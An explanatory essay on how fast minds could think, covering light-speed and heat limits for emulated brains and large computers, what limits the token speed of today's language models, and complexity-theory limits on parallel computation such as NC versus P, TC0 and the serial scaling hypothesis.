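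Faster ems would suit smaller bodies. A short limb swings and vibrates faster than a long one, so a mind that reacts a thousand times faster than a human can best control a body a thousand times shorter than a human's, one to two millimetres tall. Gravity would seem weaker and wind stronger to an em in such a body.

Conversation also becomes more local. Hanson assumes that ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. For ems at a thousand times human speed, the limit is 15 kilometres. This corresponds to a human reaction time of a tenth of a second:

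0.1 s ÷ 1,000 × 300,000 km/s ÷ 2 = 15 km

Dividing by two allows time for the reply. At a million times human speed, the distance would be 15 metres, so two ems in neighbouring buildings would notice a lag.

Hanson assumes that a typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, partly because ems up to that speed could talk to anyone in their city without moving their hardware. He expects most ems to crowd into a few dense cities, where cooling pipes would take up about half the volume. The pipes might carry in a slurry of ice and carry out nearly boiling water. These forecasts depend on assumptions about technology and economics that nobody can test yet, but the 15-kilometre limit follows from the speed of light and the reaction time alone.

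### Computers the size of planets

Sandberg's 1999 paper takes the same trade-off to its extreme with three imaginary computers. One of them, Zeus, is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its switches take about a picosecond, so a part that must stay synchronized can be only 0.3 millimetres wide. Light takes 0.03 seconds to travel from the centre to the surface, and S is about 40 billion. Connections fill nearly all the interior, and the processors form a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, where they are easier to cool. To stay at 4 kelvin, Zeus can give off only ten billion watts, about as much as ten large power stations produce.

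Uranos is a swarm of separate machines around a star, about as far from it as the Earth is from the Sun. It has far more energy and cooling surface than Zeus, so it can erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second, but messages between its parts take 11 minutes on average. Chronos, a ball of matter denser than an atomic nucleus, is only about 100 kilometres in size, but its parts would switch so fast that S is 3 × 10²⁰, higher than for the other two. Nobody knows whether stable computing parts could exist in such matter.

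Sandberg thought minds on this scale might still be unified if they were organised in levels, as the brain is. In people, fast local systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems that span more of the brain contribute when needed. A very large mind could have more such levels, with the highest ones working very slowly. Its local parts could think fast, but a thought that needed the whole machine would still be limited by the time signals take to cross it.

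### The limit for a brain-sized machine

For a machine the size of a brain, light sets a very high limit. Replacing nerve signals at 100 metres per second with light would shorten every trip by a factor of:

300,000,000 ÷ 100 = 3 million

If the switches were fast enough, such a machine could think up to about three million times faster than a brain with its parts just as well synchronised. The limit is about two million times with optical fibre and about 25,000 times with ordinary chip wires. Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of 10,000 is below all three limits.

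Heat would cap the speed at a lower level. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a machine that used the same energy per thought would need 60 million watts to run three million times faster. A sphere with the volume of a brain has a surface of about 600 square centimetres. If each square centimetre gave off as much heat as an H100 does, the sphere could get rid of about 52,000 watts, enough to run 2,600 times faster than a brain.

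## What sets the speed of today's language models

Today's language models run far slower than the limits that light and heat would allow for a brain-sized machine. When a large model serves a single user, arithmetic takes less than 1% of the time per token. Nearly all the rest goes to fetching numbers from memory and passing results between chips.

### One forward pass

A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of the request together. In decode, it writes the reply, with one forward pass for each token. Prefill makes good use of a chip's arithmetic units, because the chip uses each weight (or parameter) it fetches from memory for every token of the request. In decode, the chip uses each weight for only one token before it has to fetch that weight again. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, therefore consider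 memory the main limit on AI hardware.

A large language model's weights don't fit in the small memory beside a chip's arithmetic units. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes (GB) at one byte each, while the cache on an H100 holds about 0.05 GB. Most AI chips therefore keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, so the operator has to spread a model of this size over several chips.

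In each layer, the chips first read that layer's weights and the stored context. The stored context, or KV cache, holds two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. Its size in bytes is:

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with eight heads that store their own keys and values. For every token, each head stores a key and a value, each made of 128 two-byte numbers. At a context of about 4,000 tokens, these take up 1.3 GB, which is little next to the 140 GB of weights. At 131,000 tokens they take up 43 GB, and the chips have to reread all of it for every new token, so the model writes more slowly in long conversations.

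As the data arrives, the chips multiply and add. Each chip has only some of the layer's weights, so it computes only part of each sum. The chips then exchange their partial sums and add them up, which engineers call an all-reduce. No chip can continue until it has the total. The chips repeat these steps for the next layer, and the last layer produces the scores for the next token.

### The time per token

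Researchers at Nvidia turned this sequence into a formula. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculate the time for one token as:

time per token = the larger of compute time and memory time + exposed delay

A chip can do arithmetic on some weights while it fetches the next ones, so only the slower of these two steps counts toward the total time. The exposed delay is the time when the chip can do neither, mostly because it is synchronising with other chips.

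For Llama 3 405B, the researchers consider 128 chips that each read 4 terabytes (TB) per second and perform 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. They assume three synchronisations per layer, at 1.5 microseconds each. The model has 126 layers, and each weight takes part in two operations per token, which gives:

Reading: 405 GB ÷ (128 × 4 TB/s) = 0.79 milliseconds

Arithmetic: 810 billion operations ÷ (128 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ per second) = 0.003 milliseconds

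Synchronising: 126 × 3 × 1.5 microseconds = 0.57 milliseconds

Total: 0.79 + 0.57 = 1.36 milliseconds, or about 740 tokens per second

The paper gives 776 for a context of about 4,000 tokens. The difference seems to come from the units, because the formula also gives 776 if a terabyte means 2⁴⁰ bytes, which is 10% more than a trillion. Later slides in *Serving Intelligence* by Sankaralingam, one of the researchers, give 780.

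According to the formula, arithmetic circuits 100 times as fast would make no difference. Newer memory that reads 18 TB per second, 4.5 times as fast, would cut the reading time to 0.18 milliseconds. But the synchronising time would stay the same, so the model would be only 1.8 times as fast. Even if reading took no time, the model couldn't write more than about 1,760 tokens per second.

The assumed 1.5 microseconds is also optimistic for ordinary equipment. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives a minimum of 30 microseconds for one of Nvidia's standard methods on a machine with H100s, even when the chips add up only a single byte. With that delay, the same 128 chips would write about 82 tokens per second.

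### Why more chips stop helping

Davies and colleagues use the same synchronisation time for all their larger systems. Erdil, who had argued in 2024 that clock rates say little about the speed of AI, built a model in which this time grows with the number of chips. In its simpler form, Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the time per token as:

time per token = 2 × L × r × t × (√N − 1) + W ÷ (N × B)

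The first part is the synchronising time, where L is the number of layers, r the number of synchronisations in each layer (usually four), t the time a message takes between neighbouring chips (about a microsecond) and N the number of chips. The square root appears because a large grid of weights is best cut both lengthwise and crosswise, so each sum involves only about √N chips. The second part is the reading time, where W is the size of the weights and B the memory bandwidth of one chip.

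For Llama 3 70B on H100s, with two bytes per weight, this gives:

| Chips | Synchronising | Reading | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 |

The best number of chips is 26, so even a customer with unlimited money would gain nothing by renting more. The fastest service that ran this model on Nvidia chips in 2024 generated about 150 tokens per second, so the formula is at least roughly right.

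With the best number of chips, speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth would double a model's speed. Speed also falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. These rules apply to dense models, which use all their weights for every token. According to Epoch AI, if there were no network delay, operators could keep quadrupling the speed each time they doubled the cost per token.

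### What chips achieve in practice

Chips don't use all their memory bandwidth when they serve one user. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four kinds of Nvidia chip. The L4, a cheap chip with slow memory, ran one of the models at 81% of the speed its bandwidth would allow. The H100 reached only 27% on the same model. It has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but wrote tokens only about four times as fast.

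Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to the way graphics processing units (GPUs) like it run programs. GPUs normally split a forward pass into many small programs called kernels, and an ordinary processor has to start each one separately. Chen tested this explanation by recording the sequence of kernels once and then starting it with a single command, which cut the time per token on the H100 from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds. But reading the weights and context should take only about 4 milliseconds, so starting the kernels explains less than a third of the gap.

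Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, offer an explanation for much of the rest in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*. Even in a recorded sequence, every kernel has to set up, finish and write its results to memory before the next one can use them. Each new generation of GPUs has two to three times the memory bandwidth of the last, but the delay before the first byte arrives has not improved. They calculate that eight of Nvidia's B200 chips running GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, with four-bit weights could in theory write 3,047 tokens per second. The best result they had measured with conventional software on any Nvidia system was 256 tokens per second.

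TileRT, a newer software system, combines the whole forward pass into one program that stays on the chips. Some circuits fetch data while others calculate or communicate, and results pass directly from one operation to the next. With TileRT, eight B200s generated 494 tokens per second after a short request and 340 after a longer one, even though they used eight bits per weight, which doubled the data they had to read. Those speeds are still at most a third of what the chips' bandwidth would allow at eight bits.

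### More text from each pass

In speculative decoding, a smaller model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the large model reads its weights and synchronises its chips once per draft instead of once per token. The rule for accepting or rejecting drafted tokens keeps the probabilities of the final text the same as if the large model had written every token itself. Epoch AI found that speculative decoding could double a large model's speed at no extra cost.

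Sparse models read only some of their parameters from memory for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but uses only 43 billion of them per token, by Sankaralingam's count. In his slides, he puts its limit on 128 chips with ordinary HBM at 2,600 tokens per second. That is more than three times the limit for Llama 3 405B, although Kimi K2 has more than twice as many parameters. All the experts still have to be in memory, and sending tokens to the right ones adds communication.

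Storing each weight in fewer bits also leaves less to read, but the gain depends heavily on the software. Going from 16 bits to 4 should make reading the weights four times as fast. The three such methods Chen tried on the L4 made the model 1.05, 1.4 and 3.6 times as fast.

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, used all three techniques in a fast version of its trillion-parameter model MiMo. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026), this version writes more than 1,000 tokens per second on one machine with eight standard GPUs. The model is sparse, and Xiaomi stores its experts at four bits per weight. It kept the other parts at their original precision because using four bits everywhere harmed the model's reasoning and programming. A small model drafts a block of tokens in one pass, and TileRT runs the large model. For two weeks in June 2026, Xiaomi offered the service to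 approved applicants at three times its normal price for about ten times the speed.

A year earlier, Davies and colleagues had concluded that no hardware with this kind of memory could reach 1,000 tokens per second on large models with long contexts. Their examples were Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model with 671 billion parameters. For DeepSeek-V3 on eight chips, their limit was 52 tokens per second, which is what the formula gives if the chips read every parameter for each token. In his slides, Sankaralingam counts only 61 billion parameters as active, which raises the limit to 522 on eight chips and from 661 to 2,400 on 128 chips. The ceiling of 1,000 therefore no longer applies to sparse models.

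The formula also assumes one token per pass, but MiMo's large model accepts an average of 6.3 for programming, 5.6 for mathematics and 4.3 for work as an agent, according to The Context (2026), a website that covers AI. Xiaomi got past 1,000 tokens per second, but at that speed a programming answer needs only about 160 passes per second, or one every 6.3 milliseconds.

Diffusion models, such as the commercial Mercury 3, fill in many tokens per pass and don't need a separate model to draft them. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that such models mainly need more arithmetic, which chip designers can supply fairly easily. In the Llama 3 405B example, the arithmetic units were idle more than 99% of the time, which leaves a lot of spare capacity for a model that can use them. A later section examines whether diffusion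 suits problems that must be solved step by step.

### Memory on the chip and weights in the wiring

Other companies avoid HBM, at least for the most time-critical reads, by keeping weights in fast memory on the chip itself. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many separate chips. The processor has 44 GB of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 21,000 TB per second, over 300 times that of eight B200s combined. A Cerebras system generated about 1,500 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Shan and colleagues say no machine with eight GPUs can match that speed on a dense model of that size.

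On-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, which limits how much a chip can have. The 405 GB of Llama 3 405B would fill ten Cerebras wafers. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory of both Cerebras and Groq, which takes a similar approach, and that both companies had to add external memory.

Nvidia now sells the Groq 3 LPX, a system of many linked chips based on Groq's design that can work alongside Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia cites a test by the company Artificial Analysis in which the system ran Google's Gemma 4 31B at a median of 3,431 output tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context. *RPU* (2026) describes a proposed chip, built around memory bandwidth, that in simulations had up to 45 times less delay on Llama 3 405B than an H100 system with the same power.

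A chip can also have the weights built into its circuits, so it doesn't have to fetch them. The HC1, from the start-up Taalas, generates about 17,000 tokens per second this way. Its model has only 8 billion parameters, and running a different model would require a new chip.

### Tokens, words and thoughts

The table compares these speeds with those of people. Adults read 238 words per minute, or about 5.3 tokens per second, and speak about 150 words per minute, or 3.3 tokens per second. Some of the figures come from makers and others from independent tests that used different requests, so small differences between them mean little.

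| System | Tokens per second for one user | Compared with adult reading |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 on eight B200s with TileRT | 340–494 | 60–90 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast (OpenAI) | 750 | 140 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 848 | 160 times |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed | over 1,000 | 190 times |
| Llama 70B on Cerebras | 1,500 | 280 times |
| Celeris-1 | 2,158 | 410 times |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 650 times |
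| Taalas HC1, 8-billion-parameter model | 17,000 | 3,200 times |

A few years ago, operators considered a model fast enough if it wrote 10 tokens per second, because few people read faster than that. Epoch AI calls this standard obsolete, since models now write long chains of reasoning that nobody reads in full, and agents pass much of their output straight to other programs.

The last column shows how fast text appears, which is a poor measure of how fast a system thinks. Suppose one model writes 1,000 tokens per second and needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem, so it takes ten seconds. A model that writes only 100 tokens per second but needs 500 tokens takes five seconds. A small model may never solve the problem. Celeris-1 is one of the fastest systems in the table, but it has a low intelligence score.

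Tokens also differ in how much thought they take. Speculative decoding speeds up generation most where the next few tokens are easy to guess, such as the closing brackets of a program, and least where the model has to decide something. That probably explains why MiMo produces more tokens per pass in programming than in agent work. A step that a person takes silently in an argument might correspond to one token, a paragraph or nothing the model writes down, so there is no reliable way to convert tokens per second into thoughts per second.

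### How much faster models could become

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that the technology of 2025 was far from the fastest possible. The essay starts from the Cerebras system, which completed a programming task in about 1.5 seconds at 1,500 tokens per second, and lists ten ways to reduce the delay.

Several of them would shorten what the model has to write. A programming language designed for AI could have a huge standard library and express a whole program in a handful of tokens. The model could reason much more tersely before it answers, or reason in internal numbers that need only a few forward passes. The system could also run several short lines of reasoning at once and keep the best, or stop a pass early when a token is easy to predict. While it waits for a user to answer a question, it could prepare replies to the most likely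 answers.

Other ideas would make each pass shorter. Developers could train a smaller model to imitate a large one, merge several layers into a single wide one or remove the slowest kinds of layer. They could also retrain a model into a single network of logic gates with no separate layers. Engineers could run the chips at higher clock rates with stronger cooling, specialise them further for language models, build the weights into the circuitry or compute with light.

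With all ten combined, Branwen would not be surprised if the task took 10 milliseconds, 150 times faster than before. Rough arithmetic suggests this isn't absurd. At 1,500 tokens per second, 1.5 seconds is enough for 2,250 tokens. If a terser language cut these to 225, a system as fast as the Taalas HC1 could write them in about 13 milliseconds. But the HC1 reaches that speed with a model about a ninth the size of the one in the original test, and nobody has shown that a model that small could write the same programs.

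The essay also describes a hypothetical 100 GHz chip in a pool of coolant. Each clock cycle would last 10 picoseconds, long enough for only two or three of the silicon gates described earlier to switch in sequence. That is too few for most useful steps, so this part of the forecast would require different switches as well as better cooling.

Branwen doubts that anyone will need complicated programs within milliseconds, and is more interested in what such speeds imply about future AI. Systems no more intelligent than people could still be much faster, and that speed can be enough to win a contest. For example, a robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors, because it detects which shape its opponent is forming and responds in time.

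### Physics, engineering and price

Physics sets a minimum time for a forward pass, because each dependent step takes time and signals have to travel between parts of the machine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that a pass through Gemma 3 27B has at most 11,662 dependent steps. If each took four cycles of a 2 GHz clock, a machine with a separate circuit for every operation could complete about 43,000 passes per second, ignoring wire delays. Light in a fibre crosses a two-metre rack and returns in 19 nanoseconds, so the 378 synchronisations in the Llama 3 405B example would take about 7 microseconds if they depended on distance alone. Davies and colleagues allow 80 times as long, so distance accounts for little of the synchronisation time they assume.

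Engineers can therefore still shorten these exchanges a lot. According to SemiAnalysis, the delay between Nvidia's Blackwell chips is several times the delay between Google's or Amazon's AI chips, and Nvidia's newer Rubin chips need fewer messages for each exchange. Ma and Patterson suggest networks with fewer stops, and switches that add up the partial sums as the data passes through. They also suggest that when a message is late, a chip could carry on with made-up data or an earlier result, if the answers stay good enough. Stacking memory on top of the processor would bring the data closer, but heat escapes less easily from a stack.

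Software is an obstacle too. TileRT must plan in advance how one specific model will use every part of the chip, and a change in the model's design can make much of that plan useless. By August 2026 its public version supported only two families of models, and GLM-5.1 was already a generation old.

For many customers, price limits speed more than technology does. A GPU can read the weights once and use them for many users' tokens in the same pass, which makes each token cheaper but slower. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues measured, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. TileRT went further and gave all eight GPUs to a single request. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* puts the cost of running Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, at $0.11 per million tokens when each user gets 50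 tokens per second.

Energy use follows the same pattern. Ma and Patterson's figures for the newest HBM imply that it can read about 41 GB per joule. Reading Llama 3 405B's weights once takes about 10 joules, as much energy as a brain uses in half a second. Serving a lone user at 740 tokens per second would take more than seven kilowatts just to read the weights, but 32 users sharing each pass would split that energy between them. The last gains in speed take the most energy. For Llama 3 70B, Davies and colleagues calculate that slowing each user from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second lets a system produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

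## Problems that have to be solved step by step

An ordinary language model is designed to write its tokens one after another, whatever the task. Some tasks would take many steps in a row on any machine, which limits how much extra processors can speed them up.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a job that can't be split limits what parallel processing can achieve. If that part takes up a fraction s of the running time on one processor, and N processors share the rest equally, then:

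speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Suppose a job takes one processor ten hours, and one of those hours can't be split among processors. Ten processors cut the other nine hours to 54 minutes, so the whole job takes just under two hours and runs 5.3 times as fast. A hundred processors make it 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand make it 9.9 times as fast. The hour that can't be split still takes an hour, so no number of processors can make the job more than ten times as fast.

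John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people rarely use a bigger machine to finish the same job sooner. They take on a bigger job and wait about as long as before. If s is the unsplittable share of the time on the parallel machine, the formula becomes:

speed-up = s + (1 − s) × N

Suppose a job takes ten hours on 100 processors, and one of those hours is again work that can't be split. A single processor would need 1 + 9 × 100 = 901 hours, so the speed-up is about 90. Amdahl's formula gives the same answer, because the hour that can't be split is only about a thousandth of the 901 hours.

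Gustafson's law shows how to get more done in the same time, which doesn't help much if you need a particular answer sooner. Bigger jobs can also contain longer chains of steps that have to be done in order. If weather forecasters halve the spacing of their grid in all three dimensions, they get eight times as many points, which extra processors can share. But they usually also have to halve the time step, so the program has to take twice as many steps in a row.

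### Very few steps with many processors

In Amdahl's law, the part of a computation that can't be split among processors is fixed, but a better algorithm might shrink it, as adding numbers in pairs does for a sum. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, deals with how much any algorithm could shrink that part.

The class NC, named after the computer scientist Nick Pippenger, contains the problems that a parallel machine can solve in very few steps with a reasonable number of processors. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) formally defines it using circuits of logic gates. For an input of size n, the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, and the depth no faster than some fixed power of log n. If n is a million, log n is about 20, its square is 400 and its cube is 8,000. A simple procedure must also produce the right circuit for every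 input size, so that nobody can hide the hard part of the work in the circuit's design.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that one processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Every problem in NC is also in P, since one processor can do the work of many by doing their jobs in turn. It's often hard to tell whether a problem in P is also in NC. *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC* (Limaye and Husfeldt, 2026) gives the example of the determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. The usual method, Gaussian elimination, works through the grid in sequence, but mathematicians have found a fast parallel method.

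### Evaluating a circuit

The circuit value problem is the standard example of a problem that probably isn't in NC. The input is a list of logic gates. Each gate is either a fixed 0 or 1, or it computes AND, OR or NOT from gates earlier in the list. The question is whether the last gate outputs 1.

Anyone can find a circuit's output by working through its list of gates in order. A parallel machine can do this faster by evaluating all the gates whose inputs are ready at the same time, then all those that depend on them, and so on. That takes as many rounds as the circuit has levels, and a circuit with a million gates may have hundreds of thousands of levels.

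Some chains of steps can be shortened even though each step depends on the one before. Suppose a dealer shuffles five cards according to a list of 1,000 instructions. Each shuffle acts on the result of the last, but any two in a row amount to one combined shuffle. Helpers can therefore combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. This works because five cards have only 120 possible orders, so a combined shuffle is as easy to describe as a single one. But if 1,000 wires run from each level of a circuit to the next, they can carry 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different patterns, and nobody knows a general way to condense many such levels into a few.

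In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that the circuit value problem is P-complete, which means that it is in P and that every other problem in P can be translated into it with very little computation. The translation works because a computer is made of gates, so a program's whole run can be written out as one large circuit, with a new set of gates for each time step. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore give a fast parallel method for every problem in P, and NC and P would be the same class.

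Researchers keep finding P-complete problems with very simple rules. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (2026) proves P-completeness for a grid in which cells repeatedly take on the state of the majority around them. Researchers can prove such a result by showing how to build circuits of AND and OR gates inside the system.

### The question in December 2026

Most computer scientists believe that NC and P differ, but nobody has proved it. Even a much weaker question is open. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Graph Degeneracy and k-Core Decomposition* (Blin, Couto and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody knows whether circuit evaluation allows a speed-up that grows as any power of the problem's size, such as its square root. In the early 1990s, Mak showed that speed-ups of this kind are always possible with exponentially many processors. With a reasonable number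 of processors, the best general result the paper cites is Ryan Williams's speed-up proportional to log n.

AI models settled several old questions about computation in the autumn of 2026, but most of these concerned the total work a problem requires. In October, models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. In November, an Anthropic model proved a 1979 conjecture about the permanent, which is calculated from a grid of numbers like the determinant but with only plus signs. The proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size (NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*). Neither result settles whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem with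 easily checked answers is also easy to solve (Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains why), or whether NC equals P.

Another result from that November does concern circuits. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that an OpenAI paper on multiplying matrices also proves that any circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs at least about n × (log n)ᵃ gates, where a is some positive number. Earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems had grown only in proportion to n. The new bound does not separate NC from P, because that would require showing that a problem in P has no circuits that are both shallow and of reasonable size, and this bound does not rule out circuits of reasonable size.

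The fall of the exponential time hypothesis is a reason for some caution about NC and P too. Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis over about 25 years, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, although Williams had publicly doubted it.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), Liu, Preechakul and colleagues applied this theory to machine learning. They call a problem parallel if it is in TC, and inherently serial otherwise. TC is the same class as NC, but defined using circuits that can also include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. They hypothesize that for many important tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting how physical systems change, progress requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation.

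Sudoku, the puzzle of filling a nine-by-nine grid with digits, illustrates the difference between problems that can be split up and problems that have to be solved step by step. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many of the blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of steps. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding more solvers speeds up only the stack.

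The illustration is somewhat oversimplified, because solvers of hard puzzles often have to guess and backtrack, and helpers can try different guesses at the same time. Sudoku on grids of any size is also NP-complete, so it probably lies outside P. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that for such problems the amount of work usually matters more than the order in which it is done.

The better examples come from simulation. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. Eight rules determine each cell's state in the next row from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Researchers have proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so in general nobody can expect to predict a distant row without working through the rows in between. Billiard balls that bounce off one another and off walls can also be arranged to act as logic gates. A method that quickly predicted how any arrangement of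 balls moves would therefore evaluate circuits quickly too.

Liu and colleagues also argue that school mathematics is probably inherently serial, because a word problem is a network of small calculations, some of which depend on the results of others. That argument applies to problems of unlimited size, but a typical school problem has only a handful of steps, far fewer than the number of layers in a large neural network.

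Depth and width aren't interchangeable in practice either. In one experiment, a network with eight layers of 256 units controlled a simulated humanoid body better than one with four layers of 4,096 units. The wider network had roughly a hundred times as many connections. This supports the idea that depth matters, though eight layers is still a very short chain of steps.

### What one forward pass can do

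A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more tokens to process at once but doesn't add layers, though the longest sums take a few more rounds of adding numbers in pairs. A circuit built from majority gates, which can take any number of inputs, doesn't need those extra rounds, so its depth stays constant. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such constant-depth circuits can solve. It contains everything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, limited precision and a reasonable width can do in one pass.

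Even the card-shuffling problem is probably outside TC⁰. Models may still be able to handle very long lists of shuffles in practice, since 20 layers that each combined pairs of shuffles could handle a list of a million. A general circuit with a million levels is much harder, because nobody knows how to evaluate one in the roughly 12,000 dependent steps of one pass through Gemma 3 27B.

Recurrent networks, which were common before transformers, don't have this limit. They read one token at a time and update an internal state, so a recurrent network with 96 layers takes 96 × n dependent steps to read n tokens. Transformers do without this chain so that they can read all the tokens at once. State-space models such as Mamba, a newer design, also have a state that changes with each token, but the changes are linear, so a chip can combine many updates into one, much as the helpers combined shuffles.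 The main kinds of state-space model are in TC⁰ too.

Written reasoning lifts the limit because every token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. Liu and colleagues point out that during training, a 96-layer model processes 32,768 tokens together in 96 layer-steps. To write that many tokens itself, the model needs 96 × 32,768 layer-steps, or about 3.1 million.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, explain why the number of written steps has to vary with the problem. In a search, each step depends on what the last one found, and so does the decision to stop. A single pass cannot be extended when a case turns out to be hard, and neither can a fixed allowance of three or five written steps. In an idealised model, a transformer that writes t tokens can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer. If t can grow as a power of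 the input's size, the transformer can solve any problem in P.

These theorems show what a transformer could do with the right weights. A trained model may still write a wrong step or stop too early. A later section covers experiments on whether longer reasoning gives better answers.

### Why diffusion models may not add depth

Diffusion language models, some of the fastest systems available, also run their network many times, starting from noise or blanks and improving the whole output with each pass. Liu and colleagues proved that under certain conditions these passes add only a constant amount of serial depth, even though they run one after another.

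Their theorem applies to a network whose single pass is in TC⁰ and which has learned to estimate how to remove random noise from an output. The blanks must be in the same places for all problems of a given size, and turning the finished output into an answer must take a fixed amount of computation. The average size of a correct output can't exceed a fixed power of T, the number of passes. Finally, the following must hold for problems of every size, with the same T, ε and δ throughout:

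c × (d × (log T)³ ÷ T + ε × √(log T)) ≤ ½ − δ

Here d is the dimension of the set of correct outputs (one for a line, two for a surface), ε is an upper limit on the network's average error, c is a constant and δ is any positive margin. The left side limits how far the model's outputs can be from the correct ones. More passes shrink the d term but slowly increase the ε term.

If all the conditions hold, T passes give the right answer more than half the time. Many copies with different random numbers can then run side by side and take a majority vote, which makes errors extremely rare. Since T is the same for every problem size, the whole procedure has constant depth, and the problem must have been in TC⁰ all along. The proof shows that suitable random numbers exist, but finding them could take exponential time, so it doesn't provide a practical shortcut. (In technical terms, the theorem concerns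 the "non-uniform" version of TC⁰.)

The theorem doesn't apply if the dimension d grows quickly with the size of the problem, which could happen when a model writes out long solutions. It also doesn't apply to a network that is badly trained or does something other than remove noise between passes. Such a network could in principle carry out any computation. Many text models fill in masked words instead of removing the continuous noise that the theorem assumes.

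Experiments suggest that extra passes soon stop helping. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which a diffusion language model predicted text about equally well with 32 passes and with 1,024. Using fewer passes also imposes a simpler limit. A diffusion model that fills in 1,000 tokens in 50 passes has a chain of computation only a twentieth as long as that of an ordinary model of the same depth that writes them one by one. It saves time safely only if the shorter chain is long enough to solve the problem.

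### Typical cases and approximate answers

P-completeness is about the worst case. A fast parallel method may still work on most cases people meet in practice, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. An approximate answer may also be enough. Someone who wants to know the pressure of a gas doesn't need to follow every collision between its molecules.

Blin and colleagues discuss a problem for which theorists know how closely fast parallel methods can approximate the answer. The k-core of a social network is the largest group in which everyone has at least k friends inside the group. A program finds it by removing everyone with fewer than k friends, then everyone left with fewer than k after those removals, and so on until no one else has to be removed. One removal can lead to a long chain of others, and the problem is P-complete. Fast parallel methods can estimate, to within any factor greater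 than 2, the largest k for which such a group exists, but none can guarantee a factor smaller than 2 unless NC equals P.

For other problems, approximation doesn't help. One example is finding the highest level at which a gate outputs 1 in a circuit of alternating AND and OR gates. Even estimating that level is P-complete, no matter what fixed factor of error is allowed. Liu and colleagues used this result to construct decision problems in which every fast parallel strategy can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case.

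A machine can also shorten a chain by guessing all the intermediate results and checking every step at once. With blind guesses, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the chain, but good guesses make the method practical, as in speculative decoding.

### A problem that only looked sequential

In June 2026, *Bipartite Matching is in NC*, by Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, gave a fast parallel method for a problem whose textbook solutions all work step by step. Scott Aaronson, in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes the problem as pairing off n men and n women so that everyone gets a willing partner, which is the same as assigning workers to jobs. He notes that the result settled a question open since the 1980s.

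Suppose Ann can do jobs 1 and 2, Ben can do 1 and 3, and Cara can do 2 and 3. If Ann takes job 2 and Ben takes job 3, no job is left that Cara can do. The usual algorithms repair this by moving Ann to job 1, which frees job 2 for Cara. With thousands of workers, a program may need a long series of such repairs, and each depends on the assignments left by the earlier ones.
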